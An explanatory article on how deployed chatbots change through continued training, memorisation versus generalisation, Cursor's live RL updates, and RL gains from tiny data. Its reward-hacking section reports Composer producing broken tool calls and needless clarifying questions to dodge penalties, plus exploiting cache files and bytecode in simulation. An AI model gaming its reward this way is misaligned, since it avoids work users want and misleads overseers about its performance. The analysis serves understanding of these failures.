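# How a deployed chatbot improves through further training, and how learning differs from memorising in a language model

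## How a chatbot is updated, and what learning and memorising mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is an online service built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. Its answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains the model, copies the finished weights onto its servers, and uses the same copy to answer many people. From time to time it trains the model further and swaps in the new weights, and users may then find that the chatbot has become better or worse at mathematics overnight, or that its tone has changed. Companies also change other parts of the service without changing the weights, and the effect can look the same to users. To explain an overnight change, we need to know what the company changed and, if it changed the weights, whether the model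 gained a skill or stored some answers.

### Weights and the training step

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that the weights usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until inputs lead to useful outputs. A company deploys a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

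Training proceeds in small steps. The training program feeds the model some text whose continuation it already has. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula then turns the error into a single number, the loss. The usual formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.12 gives 2.12. Calculus supplies the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

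new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of 2, a training step changes a weight from 0.500 to 0.498. A user would notice almost no difference after one such step, but a training run has thousands of them or more. The model uses the same weights for arithmetic, French and cookery, so a step that lowers the loss on new examples can raise it on old ones. In severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, the model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

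When people talk to the finished chatbot, the servers run only the first half of this procedure. They compute probabilities from the text, but they don't compute a loss or change the weights. Praising the chatbot for a good answer therefore doesn't change its weights, as Transformer points out, though the company may keep the conversation and use it in a later training run.

It is mathematically possible to update a chatbot's weights continuously while people use it. But all users share one copy, so hostile users could push it towards racist answers and well-meaning ones could erode its earlier training. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, researchers have not yet made updating during use robust enough for large language models. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an article in the Gradient Flow newsletter, says trust is as much an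 obstacle as tooling, since a company would need good answers on privacy, poisoned data, testing and rollback before it allowed routine updates.

A particular worry is that training can be hard to reverse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a search index, but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is true of removing one pattern while keeping everything else, but a developer who has kept the previous checkpoint can easily undo a whole update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags. The normal practice is therefore to train a copy away from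 the public, test it, swap it in, and keep the old model.

### What may have changed by the next morning

A chatbot's answer depends on its weights, the text it is given, and settings such as how long it may reason before replying. Much of that text doesn't come from the user. It usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company, and may then include notes from earlier conversations and passages from a web search. The model can use all of this without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning.

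The table sorts the possible causes, with examples from the release notes already mentioned and from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| What the company changes | Do the weights change? | Example from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint under the old name | Yes | 3 October 2025: GPT-5 Instant, after training to recognise signs of distress |
| A new default or fallback model | Yes: users get a different set of weights | 6 July 2026: GPT-5.5 Instant Mini takes over from GPT-5.3 Instant Mini for users who reach their limit |
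| Routing, the choice of model for each message | No: another existing model answers | 3 October 2025: sensitive conversations start going to GPT-5 Instant |
| The system prompt | No | 22 January 2026: a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant |
| Reasoning time | No | 10 January 2026: shorter reasoning in GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Tools and search | No | 23 September 2026: plugins become available in voice conversations |
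| Saved memory | No | 4 June 2026: automatic updating of notes about the user |

A chatbot's saved memories are notes in a separate database, and the service pastes the relevant ones into the conversation, though this feels like learning. Search also adds text to the conversation, so a chatbot can discuss this morning's news with weights that are months old. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically revises the system prompt that opens every conversation in its Claude apps, and that these revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside programmers call the model. The same weights can therefore seem to improve in the app but not in software that uses the API.

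Announcements do not always make clear what caused a chatbot to change. A new name generally means new weights, as with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list under 9 November 2026. But when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 24 June 2026, it kept the name, promised better handling of advice, planning and shopping questions, and did not explain how it made the changes. Further training is the likely explanation, though a revised prompt could have contributed.

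A product can change noticeably while the model's weights stay fixed. In spring 2026, users complained for several weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to separate changes in the product. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning made the screen appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every turn, so the assistant progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 in the final reply. It removed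 the line on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

These changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problem at first. This account comes from Anthropic itself, though it is detailed and rather unflattering. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the underlying weights were not affected.

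The dispute over whether a system that improves only through notes and prompts has "learned" anything is partly about words. But Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that managing context and preventing forgetting are only part of the problem. To trace a particular gain, it is more useful to ask what the system was allowed to change, a question taken from AI Engineer's technical guide *Continual Learning*.

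### The main kinds of continued training

Continued training means further adjusting the weights of a model that has already been trained. It starts from a checkpoint, so the model keeps most of what it learned before. Developers often mix in some old data, but they don't need to start again, so Transformer overstates the case when it claims that they must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. The kinds of continued training differ mainly in what the model trains on.

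In further training on raw text, the model continues to predict the next token, now on new or better-chosen documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, states that its 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $2.75 million. One stage in the middle consisted of two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens and 512 chips. It took about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $74,000 at the same rate.

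A developer can update a chatbot by collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to make those answers more probable. This is the most common form of fine-tuning, which means continued training on a comparatively small set of examples. It takes little time or money. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), training a 4-billion-weight model for three passes over 9,000 examples took about an hour and a half on one machine with four graphics processors. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) gives a cost of about $100 for fine-tuning a model of that size on 500,000 examples. A related method trains the model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. For that stage, the *Olmo 3* developers needed about 18 hours to try a full range of learning rates, with 64 chips per job.

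The first training costs much more than fine-tuning because it processes far more tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model with 4 billion weights on 320 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 4 billion × 320 billion, or 7.7 × 10²¹, operations. An A100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.24 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job takes some 17,000 chip-hours and costs about $26,000 at $1.50 per chip-hour. A model with a hundred times as many weights costs about a hundred times as much per token to train.

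In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training step makes higher-scored answers more likely. The data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the version of the model being trained. RL is slow because the model must write out its answers before they can be scored, which is why it used the most computing in *Safety Mid-Training*. For a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics problems, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* estimates about $0.0005 per prompt, or $50 for 100,000 prompts. Larger models that write long solutions cost much more. The final RL runs for the first *Olmo 3* reasoning model spanned about five days. After releasing it, the developers continued their best run for 21 more days on 224 chips to make version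 3.1, which comes to roughly $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

**A small add-on set of weights.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's original weights and trains a small extra set, called an adapter. Because LoRA only determines which weights are trained, a developer can combine it with any of the methods above. Suppose one layer of the model holds a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. Transformer compares the memory an adapter needs to that of a short iPhone video, and doubts that the method can produce large changes in skill. LoRA mainly saves memory and storage. Each training step must still pass the text through the whole frozen model, so the time and cost are usually only somewhat lower than for ordinary fine-tuning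 on the same examples.

These prices cover only computer time on small and medium-sized open models, not staff, failed runs or data collection. Big companies rarely publish their own figures. Still, at these prices, an update within hours is plausible if the amount of training is modest.

### Memorising and generalising

If the weights did change and the new checkpoint gives more right answers, the model may have stored those answers or acquired a way of working them out.

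A language model memorises when its weights store information about particular training examples, sometimes word for word. It generalises when it performs correctly on cases that were not in its training data and could not be looked up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines unintended memorisation as the information a model contains about a specific dataset, and generalisation as the information it contains about the process that produced the data. For a list of sums, the dataset is the list and the process is addition.

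A language model can both learn and memorise. A chatbot may recite a famous speech exactly and also write a grammatical sentence that nobody has written before. If a model trained on a list of sums repeats a misprint from the list, such as 47 + 38 = 86, but adds correctly everywhere else, it has memorised one example and generalised from the rest. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a model learned or memorised a particular answer, since one description rarely fits the whole model.

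### Ten thousand sums

There are 10,000 ways to write a sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, counting 23 + 58 and 58 + 23 separately. If we train a model on 3,000 of these sums, chosen at random, and set aside the other 7,000, training might produce either a lookup table of the 3,000 answers or the rule for addition.

| | 3,000 training sums | 7,000 other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | about 0.5% to 1% |
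| Rule | 100% | 100% |

The low figure is the accuracy expected from guessing. The answers range from 0 to 198, so a random guess is right once in 199 tries on average. Always guessing 99, the most common answer, is right once in 100 tries, because 100 of the 10,000 sums equal 99.

The table and the rule give identical answers on the training sums, so no score computed from those answers can distinguish them. The training loss cannot distinguish them either, because both can bring it close to zero. A model also cannot be assumed to be too small to store a table. Storing 3,000 answers takes about 23,000 bits, which some 6,400 weights could hold at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in GPT-style models. If only the answers are available, the only way to distinguish the two is a held-out test, which uses items kept out of the training data. The test can be short, because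 a table that guesses right 1% of the time has about one chance in a million of passing three random held-out sums.

A held-out test can mislead if its items are too close to the training data. Suppose a lookup table can also swap the two numbers in a sum. About 30% of the held-out sums appear in the training data with their numbers swapped, so the table scores about 30% on the test even though it still cannot add. This is why the definition of generalisation requires cases that "could not be looked up" as well as being absent from the training data. A strict tester would put both versions of a sum in the training set or both in the test set. A chatbot's training data include much of the public web, so its testers would have to find paraphrases, translations and copies of the test questions, which is much harder to do completely.

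A good score also applies only to the kind of case in the test. A model that gets all 7,000 sums right may still fail on six-digit numbers. Training may also have made it worse at another skill. AI Engineer gives an example with invented figures for three skills, each with its own held-out test. The latest round of training raises the average score from 65% to 76%, but the score on the first skill falls from 85% to 70%.

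## A coding assistant retrained every few hours

Most developers release a new language model every few months. Anysphere, the company that makes the code editor Cursor, updates two of its models several times a day by training them on customers' reactions. The first, Tab, completes code while a programmer types. The second, Composer, is an agent that carries out whole tasks on request, such as finding and fixing a bug, by reading files, running commands and editing code. Anysphere has described both systems in some detail, though nearly all the figures come from the company itself.

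### When Tab should make a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and they can accept the prediction by pressing the Tab key. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). The code often isn't enough to predict what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

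A separate filter can do this job. In 2022 a programmer, Parth Thakkar, found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab itself.

The method is a policy gradient. "Policy" is the technical word for a model that chooses actions, and here the possible actions are the various suggestions and silence. Tab acts with some randomness, Cursor records the reward that each action earned, and the training program moves the weights along this gradient:

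∇J(θ) = average of [ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the programmer's code, and a for the action. R is the reward, J is the average reward, and π is the probability the model gives the action. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the action more likely. Multiplying ∇ log π by the reward makes this change larger for well-rewarded actions and reverses it for those with a negative reward.

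The formula follows from a short calculation. For a given state of the code, the average reward is the sum of π × R over all possible actions. Its gradient is the sum of ∇π × R. Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, this equals the sum of π × R × ∇ log π, which is the average of R × ∇ log π over the actions the model takes. Cursor can therefore estimate the gradient from what Tab shows and what programmers accept.

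The reward determines how cautious Tab becomes. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show suggestions only above that threshold. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

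Training can find the threshold without anyone supplying the acceptance rate p. Suppose that in some situation Tab shows a particular suggestion half the time, and programmers accept it 40% of the time. Suppose also that a single weight w controls the probability of showing it, through the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At a probability of one half, log π for showing the suggestion rises by 0.5 per unit of w. In 200 such situations, Tab shows the suggestion 100 times. The 40 acceptances contribute 40 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 15, the 60 rejections contribute 60 × (−0.25) × 0.5 = −7.5, and the silences contribute nothing. The total is +7.5, so the weight rises and Tab shows the suggestion more often. At an acceptance rate of 10%, the total would be −7.5, and Tab would show it less often.

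The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If, for example, the previous model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and programmers would still accept about 25, but rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Tab improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. The model still has to generalise, because each request concerns code that somebody is writing at that moment, so it cannot have memorised whether they will accept the suggestion.

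### Why the data must come from the current model

The average in the formula runs over actions that the current model takes. One training step changes the weights, so the stored suggestions then come from an older model. Suppose a step cuts the probability of a suggestion from 50% to 10%. The old records still contain it in half of all cases, so a second step on the same records would give it five times its proper influence. The records also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model would make.

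Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint and collects on-policy data from it before taking the next training step. For Tab, this took one and a half to two hours.

A developer can also correct old data by multiplying each example by its new probability divided by its old one, here 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. This works only while the old and new models remain similar. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit with an experimental system that trains a model while it is in use. With one common RL method, reusing each example for up to 25 training steps improved results, but at 50 steps training became unstable.

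Tab has become a favourite example for researchers who want deployed systems to keep learning. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that the best systems should never stop adapting if they still receive a reward after release and the world is too complicated to master in advance. They cite Tab's 21% and 28% as evidence, but those figures compare a new model with an old one, not with one that Cursor trained on the same amount of user data and then left alone.

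### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer gets most of its training before any customer sees it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, and then applied RL on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. A simulated session can reproduce the user's computer quite well, but it is much harder to reproduce the user. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an extra stage that uses real customers. It has the following cycle:

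1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, to look for significant losses.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own working sessions. Half of the tasks require changing at least 181 lines of code, and the requests are short and often vague. Such a test can show that a checkpoint has lost an important coding skill, but only if the tasks require that skill.

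Moving a new checkpoint to the servers is itself difficult because the full model is about a terabyte. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with engineers from Cursor and its supplier Fireworks, explains that a training step leaves many weights unchanged. Fireworks therefore sends only the differences, which can be 20 times smaller than the full model. The transfer usually takes under a minute, and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

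Learning from customers is also slow because a request normally produces only one attempt. In simulation, Composer can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the good attempts with the bad ones. If a customer is unhappy, the model may have done badly or the task may have been very hard, and Cursor can't tell which from one result. It therefore has to average over a huge number of sessions for each training step. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that keeping the data fresh leaves the chips idle for long periods.

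### Frequent updates and small gains

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which serves two versions to randomly separated groups of users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users, or the number of updates between the two versions. If 10% of replies had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce this to 9.7%, or about three fewer dissatisfied follow-ups per thousand replies. That could matter for a product with many users, but an individual programmer would hardly notice it. The largest change was in waiting time, which can fall without the replies becoming more skilful.

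A five-hour cycle allows at most 34 releases a week. We don't know how many releases produced the gains in the table, so we can't calculate the average gain per release, but if there were several, it must be smaller than the totals. Some releases may have made no measurable difference or made the model slightly worse. We can't infer how quickly Composer improves from how often Cursor updates it.

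Cassano similarly said that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because a bad model would attract no users and so no feedback. Larger gains come from the earlier stages. In the simulated training of Composer 2, the average score on held-out tasks rose, and so did the score for the best of several attempts. If RL had only made the model choose its existing good answers more reliably, which is called elicitation, we would expect the average to rise while the best-of-several score stayed about the same. Cursor has not published this comparison for live training.

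Cursor has kept the method. In August 2026 Cursor's website still described shipping an improved Composer checkpoint several times a day.

### Two ways to raise the reward without helping

In reward hacking, a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The model does not need to plan this. If an unhelpful action happens to receive more reward than a helpful one, the policy gradient will make the unhelpful action more common.

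Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, presumably because they seemed useless. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets −1, and the model succeeds at some hard task one time in five. A genuine attempt then gets −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and gets no penalty. Training makes genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely even though they are never rewarded. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem, but they fixed it by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

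Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Some questions are useful, because users' requests can be ambiguous. But asking more questions never lowered the model's reward, and the rate of editing dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

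Both hacks follow the same reward arithmetic as Tab's silence. Cursor gave silence a reward of 0 so that Tab would make no suggestion when one was unlikely to be accepted. In Composer, broken tool calls and questions accidentally became safe options, and the model used them to avoid work that users wanted done.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real people trying to finish their work will complain. Cassano offers some support for this, reporting that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks that work only in the simulation. Training on real sessions avoids this problem because there is no simulation to exploit.

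However, Cursor's own examples give the claim only limited support. The reward favoured both hacks even though real users were present, and the company discovered the excess of questions through monitoring. Monitoring also works in simulations. During the simulated training of Composer 2.5, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in another task it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits automated monitoring tools with finding both. Cursor's staff also noticed, without any customers involved, that the training of Composer 2 had produced long passages of reasoning inside code comments.

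Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking arises exactly when the reward fails to capture what users want. Users can expose a hack if it soon annoys them and their annoyance shows up in the data. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so users are less likely to expose a security hole that causes trouble six months later. They may even reward a hack they enjoy, for example by giving flattery a thumbs-up. A missed hack may also affect other tasks, since some experiments have found that cheating learned in training can spread to other behaviour.

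### Can a general chatbot learn in the same way?

Programmers give unusually clear feedback. They accept a suggestion or ignore it, keep an edit or delete it, and can often run the code to see whether it works. A person who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may not know whether the answer is right, and may leave without giving any feedback. The argument by Behdin and colleagues applies only to systems that still receive a reward after release, and it is unclear what that reward should be for much of ordinary conversation.

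xAI presented its chatbot Grok 4.20 in February 2026 as a model that would learn from week to week. There is evidence that data from use enter Grok's training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes safety training that combines fine-tuning with RL, on a mixture of synthetic data and "production data", meaning data from the live service. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question of whether user interactions with the model went into training, subject to opt-outs. Grok 4.6 came from further training of the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, partly on anonymised data from work in Cursor, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6*. So feedback from programmers can end up in a general chatbot too.

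None of this establishes that Grok learns on a weekly cycle. A new version can use conversations that are months old, and a weekly improvement can come from a new prompt or search tool. LatestLY reported that Grok 4.20 Beta 2 followed instructions better, made fewer false claims about its own abilities, and handled mathematical notation and image search better, but this list doesn't show which changes came from new weights. To check the claim of weekly learning, outsiders would need dated checkpoints, a description of the data behind each one, and scores on the same held-out tests. There is more evidence for Cursor's training cycle, because Cursor has published an account of it and at least a few measured effects.

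Researchers have made more progress on the question of the reward. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains about the extra words. The training program shows the complaint to the same model and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. "YES" remains likely, but the words after it become less likely. For each token, the program computes:

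log (probability with the complaint in view ÷ probability without it)

If a token's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.03, the result is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely in similar situations. A positive result makes it more likely. If the next message changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing from it. The method is called self-distillation because the model that has seen the complaint acts as a teacher for the model that hasn't. No one has to label the answers as good or bad.

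Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on about 14,000 real conversations. They used both a set that other researchers had selected for its informative feedback and a random set of the same size. The scores for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, were:

| Test | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answer quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
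| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and training on the random conversations slightly reduced the score in mathematics and coding. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 in general answer quality but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard problems. The method still clearly beat plain imitation. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the chatbot answers in the same conversations, its general quality score fell to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older models, and users had said they were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations.

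These gains seem to come more from eliciting what the model could already do than from teaching it new knowledge. The model could already write a better answer once it had read the complaint, and training makes it more likely to do so without one. Cursor used a related technique in Composer 2.5. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a reminder of the available tools and moved the weights towards the answer the model gave with the reminder.

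A model can also learn from its own experience, without comments from users. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Dong, Ye and colleagues had small models play text games without knowing the rules. A model wrote notes on what it had learned, and was then trained to play without the notes as it would have played with them. In Frozen Lake, which requires crossing a grid without falling into a hole, Qwen3-1.7B won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its notes in view, and 31.1% after training. With notes from a larger model instead, it won 22.7% after training. Training on answers the model gave without the notes (on-policy training) largely preserved its ability to follow instructions, whereas training on answers it gave with the notes caused a clear decline.

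The Frozen Lake test is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because its grid has only nine squares. Under the game's standard rules, the start and the goal occupy opposite corners, which leaves only 21 ways to place two holes on the other seven squares. The 128 test maps must therefore contain many repeats, and most of these layouts had probably appeared in training. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid of 36 squares, allows far more layouts, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on it rose from 7.5% to 21.4% after the first round of training.

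Fallah and colleagues tested learning during use by having a Qwen3-8B model follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to get it to break them, adapting its attacks as training went on. The first model's success rate rose from 27.2% to 75.2% over 100 scenarios, though the final figure includes scenarios it had trained on. On later scenarios it hadn't yet seen, its success rate averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for a version that only had earlier examples in its context. This is good evidence that the model had acquired a more general skill. But an automatic checker decided whether each reply obeyed the rules, and a company whose chatbot talks to the public has no such checker for most conversations.

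### Hostile users and Microsoft's Tay

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that self-distillation cannot by itself tell a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. In their experiments, after only 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. A company that trained one shared model this way would have to decide whose corrections to accept.

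The standard warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours, blaming a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in the system. Many of Tay's most notorious posts came from users who told it to "repeat after me" and then supplied the words. Copying a sentence on request requires no learning, since the sentence is already in the conversation, so these posts don't support the common description of Tay as a program that learned racism from the internet in a day.

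Tay also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated. These could have come from that day's conversations, from the public data Microsoft had used to build it, or from both. Microsoft never published a breakdown, so we cannot say what share of Tay's output was learned from its users. Microsoft could have found out by asking the version from before launch and the version from 16 hours later the same questions, in fresh conversations with no text to copy.

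## Large gains in mathematics from very little training

In April 2025, researchers doubled a small language model's average score in mathematics by training it on a single problem. Two months later, another team got large gains by rewarding answers at random. One problem contains very little mathematics, and random rewards contain none, so most of the improvement must have come from something already in the model's weights. The model may have had an ability it rarely used, or it may have memorised the test answers.

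### One problem, almost two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an Alibaba mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it repeatedly on a single geometry problem, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

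Training on an easy problem about the wind on a sail worked nearly as well. The pressure P on a sail of area A in wind of velocity V is P = kAV³. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, so k is 1/256. For 32 pounds on 4 square feet, V³ must be 2,048, and V is about 12.7. The dataset wrongly gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training therefore made the model memorise a slightly wrong answer, but the model also solved about 190 more of the 500 test problems afterwards.

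The experiment used very little data but many attempts. In each training step, the model answered 128 copies of the problem eight times each, for a total of 1,024 attempts. It reached its best MATH-500 score with the sail problem at step 1,860, after about 1.9 million attempts. The researchers had also trained a model on all 1,209 problems to decide which ones to try. The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect, since most of the others they tried raised the MATH-500 score by around 30 points.

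The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75, and the policy gradient makes the six right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, the rewards give the model nothing to learn from. Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time, yet when that problem was the geometry one, its average test score rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Part of the late gain depended on an extra term in the loss that favours varied output. By step 1,860 of the run on the sail problem, the model's working on that problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with correct steps, but its working on test problems was still readable.

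Wang and colleagues also changed the answer that earned the reward. The scores below are the best each run reached, so they slightly overstate how well all the trained versions did.

| Answer rewarded on the sail problem | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
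| 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| None, only the term favouring varied output | 63.4% |

The model had practically no chance of giving the rewarded answer, 929725, so it could learn nothing from the rewards. Its score still rose by 28 points, nearly three quarters of the gain it made when trained with the dataset's answer.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this gain to fixing the form of the answers, both when the model was trained on some single problems and when it was trained on the full set. On one test problem, for example, the original model copied out the question and then repeated the word "Highlight" without giving a final answer. The researchers found that training on the sail problem also brought a clear gain beyond such fixes.

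Other models and subjects benefited less. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved its six-test average from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on the sail problem, compared with 19.8% after training on all 1,209 problems. Training the Qwen model on the geometry problem raised its score on ARC-Challenge, a hard test of non-mathematical reasoning, from 30.2% to 33.4%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects works better.

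### Rewards that contain no mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model in the same family. They used a normal number of training problems but replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
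| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

On Llama models and on OLMo2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, the wrong and random rewards usually left the score unchanged or lowered it. This suggests, as Shao and colleagues argue, that the Qwen models improved because the training elicited abilities they already had.

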